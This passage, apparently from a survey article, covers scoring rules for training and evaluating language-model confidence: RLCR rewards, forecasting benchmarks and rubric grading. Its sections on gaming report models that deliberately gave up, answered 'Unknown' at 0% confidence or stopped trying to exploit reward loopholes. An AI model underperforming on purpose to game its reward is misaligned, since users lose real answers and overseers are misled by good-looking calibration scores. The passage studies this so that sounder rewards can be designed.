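After RLVR on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error equaled its error rate on both familiar and new tasks, as it would if the model gave 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by less than one point on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its calibration error was still 0.21 or more, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

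The improvement on HotpotQA is mostly in calibration. A constant forecast of 62%, the model's accuracy, would have had a Brier score of about 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. So the model learned how often it was right overall, but only a little about which answers were right.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

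*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison on mathematics with three models. Each cell shows the RLVR result, then the RLCR result.

| Model | Familiar tasks: accuracy | Familiar tasks: calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 47.6% → 46.0% | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 47.2% → 51.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 |
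| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 40.5% → 42.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 |

Calibration improved in every case. The claim that accuracy barely drops had weaker support, since the Llama model lost more than seven points on familiar tasks.

### Why the reward needs both terms

The expected Brier score of a report q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as the first section showed. Subtracting it from p gives the expected value of the combined reward:

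p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model honestly reports q = p, and that maximum is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly reports its confidence p gets an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0, the highest possible reward, so it beats an honest attempt at any question about which the model is uncertain. Where abstentions count as errors, the model can get the same reward by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This incentive exists because the Brier score is proper only for a fixed answer, and here the model also chooses the answer.

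Adding a reward for correctness does not always remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the second term is the log score, the expected reward for an honest model with probability p of being correct is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error at 0% confidence. Doubling the Brier term has a similar effect. The table shows an honest model's expected score under each reward.

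| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier | Brier only | Correctness and log | Correctness and double Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If an entry is negative, giving up on that question is better than trying. Entries are negative when the chance of being right is below about 65% with the log term, or below 50% with the double Brier term.

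### Rewards that cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Assuming that both functions are smooth, they prove that a model never gains by lowering its own accuracy, and never loses by honesty, exactly when three conditions hold:

- f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q for every q between 0 and 1, where the dashes denote slopes
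- this common ratio is never positive
- as q approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one

The first two conditions say that the reward is proper. With its sign flipped, the common ratio is the curvature from the first section.

The last condition prevents gaming. The gap between the two rewards, f(q) − g(q), is the rate at which an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right. Under a proper reward, this gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so the condition holds everywhere if it holds at 0% confidence. The Brier score alone fails, because at 0% confidence a right answer gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier score, a right answer at 0% gets 1 − k and a wrong one still gets 0, so the condition holds for any k up to 1, the weight RLCR uses.

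The log score fails at every weight, because a right answer at 0% confidence scores minus infinity. In practice, a small weight is safe if the model can't state confidences very close to zero. Tan and colleagues let models state whole numbers from 0 to 100 and converted them to probabilities, with 0 becoming 1/202. With the log term weighted by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, gaming would increase the reward only at confidences below 1/203, which the models couldn't state.

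They also prove that every reward that passes is, apart from fixed bonuses, a mixture of the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. This agrees with the earlier result about mixtures of cutoffs. One such reward, the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence earns −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR.

Two of these rewards match evaluation scores from the previous section, because evaluators and trainers both needed to score an answer together with its confidence. Subtracting RLCR's reward from 1 gives ECUAS with n = 1, and subtracting the hybrid reward from 1 gives ECUAS with n = 0.

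### Models that gave up on purpose

To see whether models exploit the loophole, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of questions with different rewards. HotpotQA-Modified has two randomly chosen paragraphs removed, so some of its questions lack the information needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | Gaming can pay? | BigMath, hardest third | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
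|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 32.3% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 65.7% |
| Log only | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier only | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and log | Yes | 27.5% | 0% | 9.5% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and double Brier | Yes | 31.9% | 0% | 28.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | No, at the allowed confidences | 31.4% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | No | 31.2% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 65.0% |
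| Brier-log hybrid | No | 31.7% | 26.4% | 40.1% | 64.4% |

The model's accuracy collapsed everywhere under the two rewards without a correctness term. The double Brier term lowered accuracy only in some cases. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones.

Replies from the last step of that training run show how this happened. On one question, the model gave the same company name eight times, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it attempted an answer twice and replied "Unknown" or similar six times, at 0% confidence. On a third, it declined to answer all eight times, also at 0%. The researchers picked these examples by hand, but they are consistent with the accuracy figures.

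On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with the log term was right only 9.5% of the time, but calibration metrics would not have revealed this problem. Its Brier score was 0.04 and its AUROC was 0.97, both far better than RLCR's 0.20 and 0.75. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is RLCR's average reward, was higher for RLCR, at 0.21 compared with 0.05.

A loophole in the formula did not always lead to gaming. None of the combined rewards did much harm on ordinary HotpotQA. The model's starting accuracy may explain some of this, because a model that starts with lower accuracy has more questions on which giving up earns a higher reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right on 16% of DeepMath questions, 28% of HotpotQA-Modified and 44% of HotpotQA. But starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, lost ten points of accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified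 with the double Brier term and none with the log term, even though the log term in theory gives more reason to give up. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when gaming appears to future work.

A reward can pass the test and still train badly. With the Brier-log hybrid, accuracy on DeepMath reached only 26%. Tan and colleagues suggest that severe penalties for overconfidence slow learning by leaving the model fewer right answers to learn from. A model that starts out overconfident gets more reward for low-confidence replies, which are less often right.

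### A small margin for difficult questions

Because RLCR gives its Brier term a weight of 1, a right and a wrong answer both earn 0 when the model states zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues had this problem when they trained the search agents described in the previous section. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, RLCR lowered accuracy by 3 to 21 points in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. On Natural Questions, their smallest model's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while its calibration error improved from 0.53 to 0.09.

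They describe this as reward hacking. That seems to conflict with the proof that an honest attempt always earns more than giving up, but the difference can be tiny. An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states 20%, and giving up earns 0. A model that starts out claiming 95% would average −0.52, so it gains 0.56 by lowering its confidence to 20% and almost as much, 0.52, by giving up. This is an inference from the formula, but it would explain why models can stop trying even when trained on a reward that is safe in theory.

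A smaller Brier weight widens the margin: at a weight of one third, the honest attempt in this example earns 0.15. At that weight, Xuan and colleagues' smallest model kept an accuracy of 44.5% on Natural Questions, but its calibration error was 0.31.

They also designed a reward with a fixed gap between right and wrong answers:

- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

The same model reached 45.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.30 under this reward. The reward is proper only if β₁ and β₂ are equal, in which case it is RLCR with a smaller Brier weight, multiplied by a constant. For example, setting both to one half gives the same incentives as a Brier weight of one third. The gap is useful, but lowering the Brier weight in RLCR can also produce it.

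### Models that use only a few confidence values

A model can learn only from the confidences it states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%. Wrong answers also had high confidence. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error, but the model still chose among a few high confidence values, and its AUROC didn't improve. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence differed by only about 10 points.

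This happens because training adjusts each possible confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. If a model says "95%" in 99 replies out of 100, it rarely states 40%, so training has few chances to reinforce 40% even when that value would earn more. Wang and colleagues prove that the total adjustment shrinks towards zero as one value comes to dominate.

In an extreme case, Tan and colleagues saw average confidence settle near 10% in a few runs, including one with RLCR's reward, and stay there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model's written analysis often expressed high confidence, so it was probably scoring its confidence from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. Most of the repeat runs didn't have this problem.

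Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40% of the answers are right, the target is 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one, so the average target across all the answers is still 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value. It learns only the confidence from wrong answers, not the reasoning.

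The paper tests five methods on Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT. RLCR, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL train answers and confidence together, while ReDoubt first trains the answers and then adjusts only the confidence. Each cell shows the calibration error without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Method | Mathematics | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
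| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.17 |

Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on new tasks. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had an error of 0.25 on new tasks, lower than RLCR alone, so a good part of the benefit comes from the fine-tuning.

### Other ways to reward confidence

ReDoubt's separate stages are another way to prevent gaming. If training can no longer change the answers, a model can't improve its score by giving worse ones, so even a log score without a correctness term is safe to use.

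*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents DCPO, which trains reasoning and confidence with separate signals. According to Tan and colleagues, its confidence reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which isn't a proper score. The absolute difference rule in the first section rewarded extreme reports because each outcome was 0 or 1, but the incentive to exaggerate should be much weaker when the target is an average over several answers.

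Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They add a penalty to RLCR's reward, based on the gap between the two confidences if the answer is right and on the reasoning confidence alone if it is wrong. On the Llama model, this recovered more than half of the accuracy RLCR had lost on familiar tasks and reduced the calibration error on new tasks from 0.28 to 0.19. However, the extra penalty rewards the model for understating its confidence. With both parts of the penalty at full weight, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. That bias helps where models are overconfident, as they were on the new tasks, but it would hurt a model that was already well calibrated.

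### Normalising rewards within a group

The training algorithm can also remove the incentive for calibration that a proper reward creates. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps update sizes stable.

Suppose a model forecasts an event that has an 80% chance of happening, and its reports cluster around 80%. Raising a report by one percentage point improves the Brier score by about 0.004 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.016 if it doesn't. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the two effects cancel on average and the reports stay at 80%. But the rewards in a group are spread about four times as widely when the event doesn't happen. GRPO divides by this spread, which makes a one-point change count the same in both cases. Because the event happens more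 often than not, training then pushes the reports towards 100%, much as the absolute difference rule would.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this overconfidence in experiments and showed that leaving out the division makes the updates approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, extends the analysis to events with several possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their experiments for this reason.

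In the example, every reply in a group is scored against the same outcome, as in forecasting. When a model answers questions, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the size and direction of the distortion may differ.

### Frontier models and open-ended tasks

The models trained on confidence rewards in these studies had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. A larger model may judge its own answers better, which would make honest confidence easier to learn. It may also learn sooner that it can earn a high reward by giving up, a risk that Damani and colleagues raise for rewards based on calibration alone.

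The training tasks were also narrow, since almost all had short answers that a program could mark as right or wrong. A frontier model also writes reports, gives advice and works for hours on software, where success may be partial or hard to judge. Even with short answers, a model learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader wrongly rejects one right answer in 20, a model that is sure its answer is right will score best by reporting 95% confidence.

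Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model given a question without enough information should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. Their experiments counted the first reply as an error, so a model that gave it honestly would have earned the lowest possible reward.

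## Forecasts of real events scored by accuracy, Brier and log

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event, such as two countries signing a ceasefire by March. The model can't choose the event, so it can't improve its score by being wrong on purpose, which was the loophole that ruined training on the Brier score alone. Proper scores are already standard in forecasting, so it is a good place to compare them with accuracy and with each other.

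### Accuracy in forecasting papers

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), studies of AI forecasters usually report one or more of four measures: the Brier score, the log score, calibration, and accuracy with a 50% cutoff. Zou and colleagues (2022) reported accuracy for Autocast, a set of forecasting questions paired with dated news articles. Halawi and colleagues (2024) and Hsieh and colleagues (2024) reported it for their forecasting systems. All three papers also reported other measures.

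Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions. Accuracy doesn't reward honest probabilities, and it is nearly useless for events that are very likely or very unlikely. As with Finley's tornado warnings, it gives no credit to a forecaster who rightly raises a probability from 3% to 40%.

### Complaints about calibration and the Brier score

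The same paper also criticises the usual replacements. Its example for calibration is a papal election in which forecasters give each of 100 cardinals a probability of becoming pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The first is perfectly calibrated, since one cardinal in 100 won. The second is not, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance won. The table shows the scores for both sets of forecasts.

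| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everybody | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for 95 | 0.010 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

The second forecaster, who is plainly more useful, gets the better score under both proper scoring rules. Her calibration looks worse partly because there was only one election. If her probabilities were right, then over many such elections the front-runner would win about half the time and the 10% forecasts would come true about 10% of the time.

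The objection to the Brier score is that, on tests that mix rare events with near coin-flips, it can reward a partial improvement on the coin-flips more than perfect foresight about the rare events. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin-flip but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster has perfect foresight about the rare events and says 50% on every coin-flip, for an average of 0.125. Another says 5% on every rare event but lowers its average score on the coin-flips from 0.25 to 0.15, for an overall average of about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks well ahead.

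If the second forecaster gets her 0.15 by honestly saying 82% or 18% on the coin-flips, the two forecasters' average log scores are nearly equal, at −0.347 for the first and −0.338 for the second. The Brier and log scores disagree when events are rarer. Perfect foresight about events with a 1% chance improves the expected Brier score by 0.010, the same as learning which coin-flips are really 60% and which are 40%. But it improves the expected log score by 0.056, almost three times the 0.020 gained from learning about the coin-flips.

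The better weighting depends on who uses the forecasts. The Brier score weights all decision cutoffs equally, so only 5% of its weight goes to people who would act on a probability below 5%. That is too little for anyone preparing for floods or epidemics, but probably enough for someone betting on elections. A low average Brier score is also little evidence of skill on its own, because a forecaster with no skill can get one on a test full of rare events.

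Paleka and colleagues conclude that every common metric has problems, and they recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If a system does better on all three, they would also want evidence that it knows something other forecasters don't, such as profits on a prediction market.

### The Brier score and the log score near certainty

The two scores differ most when a forecaster is almost sure.

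| Probability stated | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Log, if right | Log, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

As noted in the first section, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The same move improves the Brier score by 0.0001 or worsens it by 0.018. The possible loss is therefore about 250 times the possible gain under the log score and a similar 180 times under the Brier score. A forecaster choosing between the two reports should pick 99.9% only if she is more than about 99.6% sure under the log score, or 99.45% under the Brier score.

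The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how much one confident miss counts relative to the rest of the test. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so it is only about a fifth larger for a wrong forecast at 99.9% than for one at 90%. The log penalty is three times as large, and at 100% it is infinite, so a single miss gives the worst possible score however good the other forecasts are.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions and the event they favour happens in 99 of them. The first says 95% every time and the second says 99.99%. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the second forecaster higher, with an average of 0.0100 against 0.0115. The log score ranks the first higher, with an average of −0.081 against −0.092, entirely because the second forecaster lost 9.2 points on her one miss.

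Evaluators often limit such penalties by clipping, which means replacing forecasts outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, like those on Metaculus, the second forecaster's log score becomes −0.070 and she moves into first place.

Clipping, like a bounded range of cutoffs, leaves the score proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance gets the same score as one who believes it has a 1 in 1,000 chance. This loses little information on an ordinary news question, but in a test about catastrophes it would discard much of what the forecasters know. The argument for clipping is that one recorded outcome, which may be an error, shouldn't outweigh hundreds of others.

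### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

Many studies test AI forecasters on past events that the model supposedly doesn't know about. Paleka and colleagues show how such tests can leak answers. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and knows that the evaluator already has the answer in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the forecaster can deduce that she died before then. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by asking only questions whose answers aren't yet known.

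*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the benchmark, which poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from statistics, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines in a certain month than the recent average. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will step on Mars by 2030. The human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

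ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty, because forecasters who joined at different times answered different questions, and raw scores would favour those who got easier ones. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price. This doesn't change which forecast is best to report, because the market's error doesn't depend on the forecaster's report. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty with a statistical model.

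Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the result into a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100

On the Brier Index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds warn in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is not the percentage of correct forecasts. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't has 100% accuracy but a Brier Index of 51.

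ForecastBench averages the Brier scores over all the questions and then takes the square root of that average, so its index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does. If it took the root for each question before averaging, the root would cancel the square, and each question would score 1 − |q − X|, which is the absolute difference rule from the first section with its sign flipped. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect 58 points from reporting 70% and 70 points from claiming 100%. Because ForecastBench takes the root after averaging, over a long test she expects about 54 points from reporting 70% and 45 from claiming 100%.

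The original announcement called the index strictly proper because it preserves the ranking of the Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim on 5 March after two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the mistake. Preserving the ranking of final scores is not enough, because a forecaster has to choose her reports before she knows the outcomes, and averaging scores before taking the square root generally gives a different result from averaging their square roots. On a test with a single question, the index is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. With two independent questions at 70% each, a forecaster who gives the same report on both still does best by claiming 100%. The distortion shrinks quickly as questions are added. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten such questions the best report is already very close to 70%, and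 ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes another side effect of the root. After subtracting the market's error, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions and then takes the root. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on their 57 resolved market questions, and in August the average difficulty was 0.0769, so their index was (1 − √0.0596) × 100, or 75.6. It had been 80.3 in April, and they had made no new forecasts since. The average question had become harder, which lowered everybody's index and narrowed the gaps between forecasters. Differences in adjusted Brier scores don't have this problem, so they are safer for comparing results from different months.

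### Models and superforecasters in 2026

In October 2025, the superforecasters led the leaderboard with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on both kinds of question.

By July the superforecasters had lost their lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with them overall. Cassi's system, which combines several models with news searches, also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August its index on those questions was 76.6 and theirs was 75.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

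The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in April that most of the questions resolved by then were short-term. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

A separate contest on Metaculus, which used new human forecasts and scores derived from the log score, had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters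 now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard are given the market price, so a good score on a market question doesn't necessarily show skill. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. A proper score rewards this, which is reasonable because a forecaster with no better information should believe the market.

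Dominus therefore calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price they were shown, which was ten days old when forecasts were due. In August that score was 70.9. The institute's own test models averaged about 68 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. This comparison was somewhat harsh on the forecasters because it used the market's price on the due date, which was more accurate than the price they saw. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters had good evidence of beating the market, and that evidence disappears after a standard correction for testing 527 entries at once.

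### One model trained with five proper rewards

In theory, every strictly proper score rewards the same honest probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters when training a forecaster. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that is far larger than those in the training studies of the previous section.

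The dataset had 8,041 questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. Each question came with summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and the event was due 7 to 90 days after that date. Training used a version of GRPO with eight forecasts per question that omits division by the group's standard deviation. All forecasts were clipped to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

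The five rewards were all strictly proper before clipping:

- the log score
- the Brier score
- the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²)
- Beta(2,8), a mixture of cutoffs with most of its weight on low probabilities
- Beta(8,8), a mixture with most of its weight near 50%

Each model forecast every test question five times, and the table shows averages over all the forecasts. AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank the events.

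| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. Since 28.5% of the events happened, a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and the models trained with the Brier and log scores beat it by 0.039, so training with those scores roughly doubled the advantage over the constant forecast. Always answering "no" would have given an accuracy of 71.5%.

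The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the log-trained model the best log score, but the gap between them on the Brier score was only 0.0005. The models trained on the spherical, Beta(8,8) and Beta(2,8) rewards weren't the best even on their own scores. The Brier-trained model did best on the first two and the log-trained model on the third. This comparison used one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three runs each, the log-trained models averaged slightly better even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), but runs with the same reward differed by up to 0.005, far more than that gap. The log-trained models also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although one of the three was no better calibrated than the Brier-trained models.

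Beta(8,8) clearly did worst and hardly improved calibration. More than 99% of its weight is on cutoffs between 20% and 80%, so it is the closest of the five to accuracy with a 50% cutoff. Although it is strictly proper, it barely penalizes a model for forecasting 12% when an event has a 2% chance, or the reverse, and most events in this dataset were unlikely. This explanation is an inference from the formula. The result also comes from a single seed, and the researchers didn't tune the training settings for each reward, so another setup might have narrowed the gap.

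Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), more information about which events will happen, and less random noise. Most of the improvement came from reducing bias. The untrained model gave low probabilities too rarely. Of the two main rewards, Brier added more information and log removed more noise. The three-seed comparison showed the same difference.

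Taking the median of several forecasts reduces noise. With the median of five, the Brier-trained model from the main comparison scored 0.1610 and the log-trained one 0.1627. Brier training may therefore be slightly better for a user who can run several forecasts per question, and log training for one who acts on a single forecast. Both differences are small enough that another model or set of questions could reverse them.

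### How prizes for the top places undo a proper score

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. MacKay's warning about winner-takes-all prizes applies especially to forecasts of real events, because one event often affects many questions. In September 2024, before the American presidential election, a political forecaster faced dozens of questions about 2025 whose answers depended on who won. An honest forecaster would average over both results, but one who wanted first place would do better to assume one winner and answer every question accordingly, since she would have a roughly even chance of being far ahead.

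In a simple version from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin decides whether a long series of flips will come up heads two thirds or one third of the time. One forecaster always says 67% heads, another always says 33%, and an honest one says 50%. The table shows their average log scores per flip.

| Forecaster | Flips favour heads | Flips favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
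| Always 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost no chance of winning. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said afterwards that he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of coming first, not to make each one as accurate as possible. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) had already described this incentive in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. It exists in tournaments that pay only the top few places, even when the questions are unrelated.

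This can happen without any planning. If a developer tests many models with different biases on questions from the same year, the top one was probably biased towards what happened, and its score overstates its skill. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current models' forecasts consistently favour one scenario in this way, because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

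A contest can also reward forecasters for choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants to lower her average Brier score from p(1 − p) should skip any question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. If her average is 0.16, for example, she should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%. ForecastBench largely prevents this by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions and entering a forecast of 50% for any they skip.

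Early resolution can also reward dishonest forecasts. A question about whether people will return to the Moon before 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. If a website averaged a forecaster's daily scores only up to the day the question resolved, she could gain by claiming nearly 100% at first and lowering her forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by including a score of zero for each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

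Metaculus tournaments divide the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score and pay nothing for a negative total. Squaring distorts incentives less than paying only the winner, but it still rewards risk. If a forecaster's total has mean μ and variance σ², the expected square is μ² + σ², so she can gain by increasing the variance. If the questions are independent, doubling their number quadruples μ² but only doubles σ², so the incentive to take risks weakens. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. If the questions all depend on the same election, σ² can quadruple too, and adding more of them doesn't help. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

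Paleka and colleagues recommend that AI benchmarks test models over several separate periods, because a model that gambles is unlikely to be lucky in all of them. The forecast date has to change along with the questions. Otherwise, one lucky guess about an election could raise a model's score in every period.

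## Graded outputs and pass marks

A forecast event either happens or doesn't, but an essay, medical advice or a legal memo can be anything from useless to excellent. Evaluators usually grade such work with a rubric, which lists what a good response should contain or describes what each grade means. Some then set a pass mark and report the share of responses that reach it. This cutoff applies to the quality of the work, so it can't be improper in the way that a cutoff on a stated probability can, but it still affects which kind of work scores best.

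### Four ways to turn a rubric into a score

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has no pass mark. It consists of 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do, so a single response can score below zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the evaluator adds up the points, scales the total and averages over conversations.

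Negative points can discourage guessing. Suppose the right drug dose earns 5 points and a dangerous one loses 8. A model should then name a dose only if it is more than 8/13, or about 62%, sure that the dose is right.

The rubric of *WildBench* (2024) can have the opposite effect. The benchmark has 1,024 tasks that real users gave to a chatbot. GPT-4-Turbo grades each response from 1 to 10, using a checklist of five to ten questions written for that task. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. To get the published score, *WildBench* subtracts 5 from each grade, because 5 is borderline acceptable, and doubles the result.

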